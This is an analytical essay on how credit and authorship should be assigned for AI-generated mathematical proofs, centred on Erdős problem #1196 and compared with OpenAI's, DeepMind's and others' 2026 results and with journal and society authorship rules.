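The BBC program's story appeared in other languages in September, and the credit changed. The English title asks whether AI can now solve mathematics that no human can. The headline of BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* ends by crediting an amateur with solving the puzzle, although the text credits AI. Linternaute's *Mathématiques* (2026), a French article based on the BBC's reporting, also credits an amateur in its headline, and calls Price the author of the feat.

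Smaller changes in the French version have the same effect. Lichtman told More or Less that he had received a message about an amateur who had run GPT-5.4 Pro and thought the output "could be a candidate solution", but in Linternaute the amateur claims to have solved the problem. Linternaute also leaves out Barreto, so Price seems to have approached Lichtman directly. It changes Price's "clever prompt" to "une question astucieuse" (a clever question), which could suggest that he thought of the question himself.

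Both headlines also contrast Lichtman's seven years of work with the amateur's success. This is unfair to Lichtman because, according to More or Less, he spent the first four years solving #164 while also thinking about #1196, and then worked on #1196 for three more.

Summarised Essays' *GPT-5.4 Pro Solves Erdős Problem #1196*, a summary of a thread on X, misreports how the proof was produced. It calls Price a "researcher" who "guided the model through the reasoning chain" and says the proof "was not autonomously generated in a single shot". But the public chat contains one prompt with no mathematical hints, followed by a complete answer. The page also says OpenAI announced the result in June, two months after Price posted it.

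The mistake may have come from the accurate but vague phrase "prompted by Price" in Bloom's entry. Summarised Essays then concludes from the invented guidance that "human-guided AI mathematics is the current sweet spot", but its closing list praises the model for "independently constructing" the proof.

A language model probably wrote the page, and nobody seems to have edited it. The page lists {6, 10, 15} as a set that is not primitive, then shows in the same line that it is. It also gives the Erdős sum of the primes as about 1 instead of about 1.64. A mathematician would know from these errors not to trust the page, but a general reader might notice nothing wrong with the story about Price.

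### What some readers made of it

Some readers took the amateur headline literally. One replied to intercst that "fresh eyes without the weight of established assumptions" could explain the success. The reply appeared in *Amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem that stumped experts*, a thread on the Motley Fool's investment forum whose title doesn't mention AI. But Price hadn't looked at the mathematics, and the model, though it took an unusual route, had learned from the existing literature.

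On Hacker News, readers of pr337h4m's post were more interested in the AI, and the leading comments didn't name Price. Commenters argued about whether newer models are really stronger, whether combining known ideas counts as creativity, and why the free version of ChatGPT performs so much worse. One reader thought that language models connect fields more easily than people do because they know more theories and don't worry about looking silly. Another called this a kind of brute force unfamiliar to human brains. A third dismissed the models as toys for "easily impressionable idiots".

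Some of these readers came close to discussing credit. One wrote that finding the right prompt was exactly what had happened here, which would make Price's part important. Another joked that any model can solve any problem with the right prompt, since in the worst case the prompt contains the solution. How much of the solution a prompt contains is a fair test of how much credit the prompter deserves, and Price's prompt contained none of it. In the only leading comment that focused on the experts' work, a reader quoted Lichtman's low opinion of the raw output and wrote that the technique was elegant but the proof "still required a lot of work".

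## Do authorship rules allow a prompter, a model or a company to be an author?

Publishers, mathematical societies and the preprint server arXiv don't accept AI models as authors, so they would turn down GPT-5.4 Pro. They say much less about companies and nothing specific about prompters. Whether Price qualifies depends mainly on what it means to take responsibility for a proof.

### Which rules apply to the paper?

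Alexeev and colleagues posted their paper in May on arXiv, which requires authors to report any significant use of generative AI and tells them not to list such a tool as an author. Each person who signs a paper takes full responsibility for everything in it, including anything generated by AI. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension.

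Journal rules will apply only if the authors submit the paper to a journal. Many of these rules follow a statement by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers. COPE (2023) argues that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It also is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. Under the statement, human authors must disclose which tool they used and how, and they are responsible for whatever it produced. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts the statement as the society's own policy.

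Some mathematics journals require more. The London Mathematical Society's November 2025 policy, *Artificial Intelligence*, requires authors to declare any use of AI to generate ideas or to construct or verify proofs. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require authors to describe any idea or proof that came from an AI and specify where it appears in the paper. The guidelines also require authors to be human and to take full responsibility for the paper's correctness.

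The May paper would only partly meet the *Annals*' requirements. Its disclosure identifies the two theorems that GPT-5.4 Pro first proved in autonomous runs. But for the odd Banks–Martin conjecture and the result that 2 is Erdős-strong, it states only that a model helped, without describing any idea that came from the model.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), the profession's broadest statement on the subject, appeared a month after the paper. It says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". More than 4,400 people have signed it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it on the day it was published (Sorger, 2026, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*). The European Mathematical Society declined to endorse it, explaining in a statement also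 titled *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (EMS, 2026) that the discussion should pay more attention to the opportunities AI may create. The declaration only makes recommendations, so even its signatories could list a model as an author without breaking a binding rule.

### Applying the medical editors' criteria

The most explicit standard comes from medicine. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

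- Contribution: a substantial part in conceiving or designing the work, or in acquiring, analyzing or interpreting data
- Drafting: writing the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- Approval: agreeing to the final version
- Accountability: agreeing to answer for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

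These criteria don't bind mathematicians, but they separate issues that the mathematical rules combine under "responsibility". Although a proof is not data, obtaining one from a model is at least similar to obtaining a measurement from an instrument.

| Candidate | Contribution | Drafting | Approval | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Complete first proof | Wrote the first version | Cannot give it | Cannot accept it |
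| OpenAI | Built the model; no known work on #1196 before Price | None known as a company | None known | Could accept it |
| The mathematicians | Interpreted the first proof; developed the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price | Obtained the first proof | Not recorded | Presumably yes | Can accept it, but cannot check the proof |

For #1196 alone, GPT-5.4 Pro meets the contribution criterion more clearly than any person does, but it fails the approval and accountability criteria. A statement of approval from the model would commit nobody to anything, and arXiv cannot usefully suspend a program. ICMJE excludes chatbots for this reason, and also tells authors not to cite AI as an author. The model is therefore ineligible however much of the work it did. Bloom can still record in the database that it solved the problem, because that doesn't make it an author of a paper.

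Unlike its model, OpenAI can sign a copyright agreement, declare its interests and correct an error, so COPE's reasons for excluding AI tools don't exclude the company. ICMJE allows a group's name in the byline, as long as the members named as authors meet all four criteria. But OpenAI's contribution is a weak basis for authorship, because it built the model for general use and there is no sign that it directed the model at #1196 before Price did. Alexeev works at OpenAI, but he signed the paper in his own name and produced some of its Lean proofs. The *Annals* accepts only human authors, so it would reject the company anyway. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher in computer science, would do the same. Its criteria, reproduced in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, require each author to be an identifiable human being and rule out collective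 authorship.

The mathematicians easily qualify as authors of the whole paper, though it doesn't state what three of them did. For the first proof of #1196, their claim to authorship rests on their interpretation of the argument, since they neither thought of it nor obtained it. ICMJE says that editing and help with writing are not enough on their own, so someone who had only tidied up the model's text would deserve only an acknowledgment. Tao and Lichtman did more, because they worked out why the argument succeeded where earlier ones had failed.

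ICMJE says everyone who meets the contribution criterion should also get the chance to help draft and approve the paper. That group would probably include Sawin and Lowther, who worked on the invariant weight. The paper doesn't say whether anyone offered them that chance.

Price's contribution is harder to classify. He can hardly have designed the research, since he picked #1196 without knowing its history, but he did acquire the proof. People could disagree about whether acquiring it with an hour or so of a model's time is a "substantial" contribution. If it is, Gavin Leech has a similar claim because of Arb's repeat runs, although Price's run came first. Mathematicians care a great deal about priority, but it isn't among ICMJE's criteria.

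Nothing published shows whether Price helped draft the paper. He could have reviewed it usefully without following the mathematics, for example by checking its description of how the model produced the first proof. He presumably approved the final version, since arXiv treats adding an author without their knowledge as serious misconduct.

### Can Price answer for a proof he can't check?

On a strict view, Price cannot be an author. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) is a set of recommendations to AI companies, based partly on more than 600 survey replies. It describes a long-standing norm that authors should understand a paper's argument, have verified its correctness themselves and take full responsibility for its content. AGMAI points out that a person can now prompt an AI for an argument without being able to do any of these things. By his own account, Price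 was in that position on 13 April.

The usual reply is that co-authors routinely rely on one another. In a clinical trial, the surgeon and the statistician may be unable to check each other's work. ICMJE allows for this by saying that authors should know which co-authors are responsible for which parts and have confidence in the integrity of their work. The accountability criterion requires authors to ensure that questions get resolved, but they don't have to resolve every question themselves. If a reader found a gap in the proof of #1196, Price could pass the question to Tao.

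The comparison with a clinical trial is flawed, though, because the surgeon and the statistician can each answer for their own part, whereas Price's part was to obtain a proof that he couldn't assess. He can still answer for a narrower part, which is what he typed, which model he used and what came back, and anyone can check his account against the public chat. The other authors can answer for the mathematics, so someone can answer for every part of the paper, even though one author cannot follow the central argument.

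Much therefore depends on whether "full responsibility" means competence or liability. Competence means being able to defend the proof in front of an audience, and liability means accepting the consequences if it is wrong. All eight authors accepted liability under arXiv's rules. Price can do so for a proof he doesn't understand, much as a company director can for accounts that somebody else prepared. AGMAI's norm requires competence. The paper on #1196 meets that norm if it applies to the authors as a group, but if it applies to each author separately, it excludes Price and any author who takes a co-author's technical lemma on trust.

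The group reading fits better with how people write joint papers, and under it Price's claim depends on his co-authors. If he had posted a paper alone on 13 April, he would have taken responsibility for a proof that nobody yet understood. A Lean check would have settled whether the proof was correct, but authors are also responsible for what they say about earlier work. Barreto's announcement about #333 was mistaken even though the proof had passed a Lean check, because an earlier proof existed.

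Other prompters have had nobody to share the responsibility with. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that sites such as Bloom's already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are likely to be correct, but no expert has volunteered to verify and vouch for a substantial number of them. In several cases, their submitters have said they aren't qualified to do so.

### Is a released model just a tool?

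On 27 May 2026, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed a case very like Price's in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), without mentioning #1196. He was responding to OpenAI's paper on Erdős's unit distance problem, which lists only the company as author. Fortnow asked what should happen if someone outside OpenAI used a released model to answer an open question, "even with a single prompt". His reasoning, with one unstated step filled in, is as follows:

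1. OpenAI produced the unit distance result with an internal model, as an achievement of the whole organization. It can therefore be the author, much as the ATLAS Collaboration was for its paper on the Higgs boson, though it should name everyone who worked on the model.
2. Once a company releases a model, the model becomes a tool.
3. Researchers don't make toolmakers their co-authors. (Fortnow takes this for granted.)
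4. So the model's creators don't need to be authors of what other people do with it.
5. The researcher should still disclose the part the model played.

Fortnow also considers the mathematicians whose work went into the training data. He wouldn't list them even if he could, because authors cite the work they rely on and don't add its writers to the byline.

The weakest step in Fortnow's argument is the claim that releasing a model turns it into a tool. Release changes who can use the model but not how it produces a proof. Suppose OpenAI had lent Price an unreleased model and he had used the same prompt. The company would have had no more to do with #1196 than it did in April, yet by Fortnow's reasoning it might have become an author. A better test is who ran the project. OpenAI's staff ran the work on the unit distance problem, while Price, an outsider, ran GPT-5.4 Pro on #1196. Fortnow's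 conclusion about OpenAI therefore holds for #1196, even if his reason needs adjusting.

His argument gives less support to crediting Price as an author. Even if the toolmaker isn't an author, it doesn't follow that the person who used the tool is one. An astronomer gets credit for a discovery made with somebody else's telescope because the astronomer decided where to point it and understood what it showed. Price chose the problem he gave the model more or less at random, and he needed other people to tell him what he had found.

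### The student who forwards emails to ChatGPT

Fortnow tests his own view with a thought experiment. You write a paper with a student by email, and the two of you seem to contribute equally. Then you discover that the student was mostly pasting your emails into ChatGPT and sending you the answers. Fortnow thinks the student's name should come off the paper, but that publishing it as your work alone would feel strange.

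Price also gave text to a model and passed on its answer. Unlike the student, he didn't deceive anyone, since he said where the proof came from and shared the chat. But forwarding messages is not enough to make someone an author, even if they do it openly. If the student had been open about using ChatGPT from the start, the professor would probably have thanked the student and then used ChatGPT directly.

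A more important difference is that the student's emails came from a professor who was already working on the problem and could have done without the student. In April, Price took #1196 from a public list and gave it to the model on his own initiative, then shared the answer without being asked. Tao and Lichtman had no proof to work on until he posted one.

The two cases are similar enough to weaken Price's claim. He did nothing more mathematical than the student did, and his advantage is that he started the process. This also fits with Fortnow treating a person with a single prompt as a researcher while denying authorship to a student who sent many. A person working alone is the only human who could be the author, but forwarding mathematics looks trivial when a second person supplies it. Price was working alone on 13 April, and his position was much closer to the student's by May, when the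 mathematicians had turned his find into a paper.

### Should the model be named because it had the idea?

When OpenAI published ten AI-generated results in August 2026, it argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work, according to a statement quoted by Silicon Reckoner, the blog of the Columbia mathematician Michael Harris. The company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but attributed the arguments to its system. Harris, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, thinks attributing the arguments to the system contradicts the declaration, and points out that the ACM would require human authors before publishing any of the results. He concedes that the insistence on human authorship is a political position and doesn't follow logically from the concept of an author.

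One reader of the post argued that credit for a publication's strengths should go to whoever will take the blame for its faults, and that holding software accountable achieves nothing because it makes no difference to the software. Another reader agreed that this prevents an AI from being the only author but proposed, as a compromise, making it a co-author with no responsibility. Human authors already answer for the entire paper under the ACM's rules, so they would also be responsible for the AI's part.

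Tying credit to blame makes sense as long as bylines show readers whom to hold responsible. But the compromise would fix a problem. Reference lists leave out the AI disclosure, but they would include a model's name if it were in the byline. The rules may also be less settled than they look. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers questions rules that limit credit to humans in every case, though he also warns that AI could erode expertise and mathematical culture.

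### Is the prompter the only author?

A reader of Computational Complexity argued that the prompter should be the author, just as someone who publishes the results of a computer simulation is the author of that work. But people who publish simulations normally decide what to simulate and explain what the output means. Price had little part in deciding what the model would work on and did not explain its output. Prompting may also involve very little. Another reader noted that an AI had written the prompt in the unit distance work, and suggested that the author must then be whoever wrote the prompt that produced that prompt.

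Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would credit people only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce, even if they did the rest by hand. This can include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking mathematical responsibility. Price would get very little credit under this standard, because he chose the problem almost blindly and couldn't take mathematical responsibility for the answer.

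Guo's method would also deny the mathematicians Barreto and Sawin credit for the invariant weight, a formula they found themselves, because GPT-5.4 Pro reached essentially the same one in several of Arb's runs. The credit for old work would keep shrinking as models improved. The method is therefore a poor way to record who did what, although it might help a hiring committee decide which skills are still scarce.

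### Recording discovery and authorship separately

The remaining proposal is to use the byline to name the people who answer for the paper, and a separate record to state where each idea came from. A commenter on Silicon Reckoner pointed out that restricting journal authorship to humans doesn't prevent anyone from citing a result that an AI produced.

In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) proposes a site where mathematicians can examine, correct and attribute AI-generated proofs. He distinguishes the person who chose the problem, wrote the prompts and selected the final argument from the AI system that generated the text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) divides the people behind an AI-assisted proof into those who build the tools, those who solve the problem with them, and those who understand the solution and help others understand it. For #1196, these are OpenAI's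 developers, Price, and the mathematicians. The scheme gives Price his own category, although "solve" overstates his role.

For medical journals, the ICMJE strongly encourages editors to publish what each person contributed, because a byline doesn't show it. A similar short note on #1196 could say that GPT-5.4 Pro generated the first proof, Price ran the model and Barreto alerted experts, and could name the people who developed the later arguments. This would let Price remain an author without implying that he had checked the proofs. The note would also credit the model for its argument but not list it as an author.

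Such a record works only if people fill it in honestly. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) points out that researchers who expect less credit for AI-assisted results may be reluctant to mention the AI, especially if they are early in their careers and applying for jobs. One of the 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers surveyed by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and called them "good for my CV, but I am not proud of them". Price had less to lose by being open, since he had no academic career to protect and the model's role made his story unusual.

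### How do people assign credit and blame?

Psychologists have mostly studied blame for harm, which is at best indirect evidence about credit for a theorem. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated how much a human and an AI had each caused a crime and deserved blame for it. In one scenario, the AI told the human to make money, and the human decided to do it by hacking bank accounts. When one party set a general goal like this and the other chose the method, participants assigned more causality and blame to the one who did the hacking, whether that was the human or the AI.

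Price set the goal and GPT-5.4 Pro found the method. If people judge achievements as they judge crimes, they should see the model as the main cause of the proof. Yet several news outlets named Price as the solver. Journalists may have preferred a story about a person, or people may assign praise and blame differently.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews earlier findings on blame, which also conflict. In one experiment, people who read about moral violations based on real AI failures judged the AI more harshly, but their view of the people and the organization behind it did not change in the same way. Another found fairly similar levels of blame for a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. Respondents asked about harm caused by machines held both developers and users responsible and expected developers to pay more. The review also mentions the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine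 Clare Elish's term for how the nearest human operator can be assigned too much of the responsibility. Headlines that presented Price as the solver may reflect the same tendency to assign too much to the nearest human, in this case credit.

How a study measures responsibility can also matter. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined assessing loan applications with either a colleague or an AI, then used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility for a bad outcome between themselves and their partner. A single slider suits a team of two, but for the Erdős proof it would divide credit only between Price and the model and leave out the mathematicians.

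*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), a study in four countries, is closer to Price's situation because it covers credit as well as blame. It examines whether it matters that a model has been personalized for its user. Someone whose earlier work has shaped a model might reasonably claim part of what it produces. Price has no such claim, because he used the same GPT-5.4 Pro as every other subscriber.

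## How was credit assigned for other proofs found with AI?

For #1196, an outsider ran a released model, and the people who explained its proof shared a byline with him. Other AI proofs of 2026 came about differently, and comparing them shows how much the credit depended on who owned the model and who ran it.

### The unit distance paper

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1, for example, give four such pairs. Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement gives many more. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above 0 and infinitely many values of *n*.

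The model worked much as GPT-5.4 Pro had on #1196. The main difference is that OpenAI ran its own unreleased model. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems and had not trained it for this one. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, says in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex.

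OpenAI gave a model more credit when its own staff had run it, though. In April it wrote that #1196 was solved "with help from" GPT-5.4 Pro, but in May it announced that its model "has disproved" the conjecture autonomously. The company may have been more careful about an outsider's result than about its own.

The paper's only author is "OpenAI", and later reference lists, such as the one in *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026), also cite the proof under the company's name. Readers can't tell from that name whether a model or OpenAI's staff found the proof.

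### Should OpenAI have named its staff?

Four days after the announcement, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote in a blog post, *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), that the OpenAI employee Lijie Chen had used the model and that two colleagues, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, had verified the proof. Gasarch added in the comments that perhaps all three should have been authors.

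Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected. He called the result "truly an openai-wide achievement" and wrote that "singling out humans at the end of the funnel is simply inappropriate". Gasarch deferred to him.

Bubeck is right that building the model took far more work than running it, but this is a reason to name more people. The ATLAS paper that Fortnow used for comparison lists nearly 3,000 people at the end, according to Computational Complexity. Bubeck's reasoning would also give the people who built GPT-5.4 Pro a better claim to credit for #1196 than Price, who ran the model.

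Some readers were less willing than Gasarch to accept OpenAI's byline. One asked the company to name every expert it had consulted. Another pointed out that papers with many contributors routinely list them, and suspected OpenAI of omitting the names to market itself before going public.

A third reader thought that "AI as the name of the author" hid the trial and error engineers use to tune such systems. Someone replied that the paper includes the exact prompt, an AI-written instruction to prove or disprove the conjecture. The critic insisted that OpenAI must have tried many prompts, but offered no evidence. The critic also confused the company with its model, which is easy to do when no person is listed as an author.

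### The mathematicians' separate papers

Nine mathematicians, among them Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers and Will Sawin, wrote the companion paper on the unit distance problem, which OpenAI had solicited, according to Scientific American. They attribute the theorem to the company's internal model and describe their own proof as a digested, simplified and somewhat more general version. The companion paper and the announcement have separate bylines, so readers can tell who announced the proof and who explained it. Tao, Lichtman and their co-authors did similar work on #1196, but they shared a byline with Price.

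Alon and colleagues are also more specific about individual contributions. Each of the nine signs a separate set of remarks. They credit Sawin with a simplification he thought of after reading the model's proof, and in their abstract they name earlier mathematicians whose ideas the argument depends on. Bloom writes that the original proof was completely valid but that people had "significantly improved" it.

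Gowers suggests judging the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The first hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample. Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture, though the hint sounds trivial. The second would be to generalize the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third, which was to use a sequence of ever larger number systems in a particular way.

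Gowers wanted to use hints to compare the abilities of people and AI, but hints can also measure what a prompter contributed. OpenAI's prompt, like Price's, didn't give even the first hint, because it allowed for either answer.

Sawin then improved the result on his own in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (2026). The model's proof gave no value for δ, and the companion paper's version gives about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin raised this to 0.014114. Ignoring constants, *n* must have about 5 × 10^36 digits before the companion paper's exponent guarantees twice as many pairs as points, compared with 22 digits for Sawin's exponent.

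Sawin got more visible credit here than for #1196, where he was mentioned in a footnote for his formula for the invariant weight. Here he was the sole author of a paper, and OpenAI credited him with the new exponent in its announcement. His contribution was also easier to separate than it was for #1196, where the formula came out of a group discussion. Mathematicians often merge a quick improvement with the original paper, but Fortnow didn't expect that in this case. He wrote that he would have no idea how to handle a joint byline beyond listing Sawin and OpenAI.

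### How DeepMind named its teams

Google DeepMind also ran its own model on Erdős problems, but it named the people involved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 authors and marks how each contributed. Eighteen, including Barreto, worked on the mathematics and five on the engineering, with one person doing both. The other two were the principal investigators. DeepMind's May announcement of nine solved problems came from a separate team of 21, according to Quanta Magazine.

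Because the model, Aletheia, found the solutions in the January paper, much of the "mathematical contribution" was judging them. Aletheia's built-in checker reduced 700 responses to 212 that might be correct. People narrowed these to 27 for closer study, and then to 13 that answered the question Erdős had meant. The slowest step was finding out whether anyone had already published a solution. The team counted five of the 13 as new. Quanta Magazine reports four, perhaps because someone later found an older solution to one of them.

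DeepMind's labels would suit most of the people who worked on #1196 but not Price. He didn't assess the mathematics, build the system or lead a research team.

Feng and colleagues rewrote Aletheia's solutions without changing the core arguments. They believe people should always write mathematics papers, even when AI-generated content is entirely correct, because only people can take responsibility for its accuracy and for crediting earlier work.

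Crediting earlier work is difficult because a model can reproduce something from its training data without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". Barreto stresses in the paper that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to four problems, including #728, closely follow earlier human arguments. One of them, for #205, resembles a heuristic argument Wouter van Doorn had posted on Bloom's site. If the model learned from van Doorn's post, he deserves some credit, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that it did.

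### Van Doorn's view of his own papers

"A lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI," van Doorn told Quanta Magazine, explaining that he hadn't come up with the ideas. He works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics.

Like Price, van Doorn got his ideas from a model, but he can explain the results. He studies an AI's idea until he understands it, then simplifies and generalizes it. He says his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. This work qualifies him as an author under the rules that exclude AI models, and it suggests that "mostly credited to AI" is a little modest. But his statement tells readers where the ideas came from, which they couldn't learn from his name on a paper.

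### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades, mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", or reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, and the institute offers $1 million for the answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had proved that blowup can happen under a smooth outside force. The successful effort involved about 10,000 agents and lasted around 88 hours.

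OpenAI's staff guided these agents much more than Price guided GPT-5.4 Pro. The staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. After one group proved blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to pass useful findings between groups.

This guidance didn't require expertise in fluid dynamics. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck said his team had no research-level knowledge of the field and couldn't meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. Price had been in the same position with #1196, though he had far less computing power.

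Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. With help from several companies' models, they had proved blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force, but hadn't yet published the result. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about his and Alpöge's work had reached the company. He found it suspicious that OpenAI's proof also used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach.

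OpenAI confirms that it started on 1 September after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and that it later connected the rumors to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released.

Part of the dispute concerns Codex, because Buckmaster says the pair had put all their drafts into it. OpenAI first wrote that anonymized data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. The next day it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. This denial is firmer, but it covers only Buckmaster's prompts from those two months. Buckmaster says he doesn't know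 whether OpenAI used the data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

Two facts support OpenAI. Its agents proved a different theorem from the pair's, because they solved the Euler problem without an outside force. The general approach was also already public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it, and Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

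But the rumor may have helped OpenAI even if its agents never saw a draft. Hearing that someone has solved a problem is a hint in Gowers's sense, because it makes the problem look worth attempting, and Price had no such hint for #1196.

### The argument over names

OpenAI and the two mathematicians also disagree about the authorship it offered them. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck promised the pair "all the academic accolades". At the time, he believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. After learning they had solved only the Euler problem, he discussed making Buckmaster the lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof.

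Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck replies that he never asked for this on Alpöge's own work, but thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. They may be describing the same remarks, if Bubeck was talking about the rewrite and Buckmaster thought he meant the pair's own paper. TNW reports that Buckmaster turned down OpenAI's offers.

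Buckmaster could have earned authorship by rewriting the proof, as Tao and Lichtman did for #1196. But Tao and Lichtman had already done that work when they signed their paper, whereas OpenAI discussed lead authorship with Buckmaster before he had rewritten anything. The proposal also fits poorly with Bubeck's position in May, when he objected to naming the employees who ran and checked a model. He was now willing to name an outsider who had done neither.

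Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work. Price had little reason to worry about this, because he gave the model a public problem and posted its answer himself.

### Why priority is a different question

Buckmaster's account raises a question of priority, meaning who had a result or an idea first and whether anyone else learned of it from them. That question can be answered from dates, messages and access logs. Dividing credit between a person and a model depends instead on what each contributed to a single proof, and the evidence for that is mainly the prompts and the model's output.

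Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. OpenAI recognizes that the pair proved the forced Euler result first, but that doesn't show how much of the pair's proof came from AI. Even if logs proved that OpenAI's agents never saw the pair's drafts, people could still disagree about whether the agents, the staff who guided them or the company deserved credit for the Navier–Stokes result.

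Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a claim to credit no matter which team came first. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

The question for Erdős problem #397 was simply who found the counterexample first. DeepMind's Aletheia had found it before other people announced the same one, and DeepMind could have used its logs to prove this. But the problem turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and Feng and colleagues wrote that they were "content to cede priority". For #1196, nobody has claimed to have had the proof before Price posted it, so only the division of credit is in dispute.

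### Was there a settled practice?

AI companies still followed different practices in September 2026. DeepMind listed people, while OpenAI used its own name for the unit distance paper and named none of its staff in the Navier–Stokes announcement. Mathematicians also disagreed, and according to Silicon Reckoner, several refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they thought an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes be an author.

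Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as a co-author since the 1980s under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. The name refers to an early computer of his, the AT&T 3B1; *shalosh* and *ekhad* are Hebrew for "three" and "one". Ekhad is the sole author of a 1990 paper that gives a very short proof of Dixon's theorem, an identity about sums of binomial coefficients.

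Zeilberger's joke caused little confusion about who was responsible, because mathematicians knew that he wrote the programs and could answer for the results. Listing GPT-5.4 Pro as an author of the paper on #1196 would have been different, because OpenAI built the model, Price ran it and other people could explain the proof.

| Case | Who owned the model | Who prompted or ran it | Who wrote the paper | Who was named |
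|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1196 | OpenAI | Price | Mathematicians; Price's part not recorded | Eight people, including Price |
| Unit distance | OpenAI | Chen, with a prompt written by AI | The model; people edited it with Codex | "OpenAI" |
| DeepMind's January paper | Google DeepMind | DeepMind's team | People, from Aletheia's solutions | 24 people, by type of contribution |
| Van Doorn's recent papers | OpenAI, where he used ChatGPT | Van Doorn | Van Doorn | Van Doorn |
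| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff | Not stated in the announcement | "An internal OpenAI system" |
| Ekhad's papers | Zeilberger | Zeilberger | Zeilberger | Ekhad, often with Zeilberger |

OpenAI and DeepMind both ran their own models, so owning the model doesn't by itself explain why one company listed only itself as the author and the other listed 24 people. Price probably benefited from being an outsider. Like Price, Chen got a proof by running a model, and for a much more famous problem, but the byline lists only Chen's employer.
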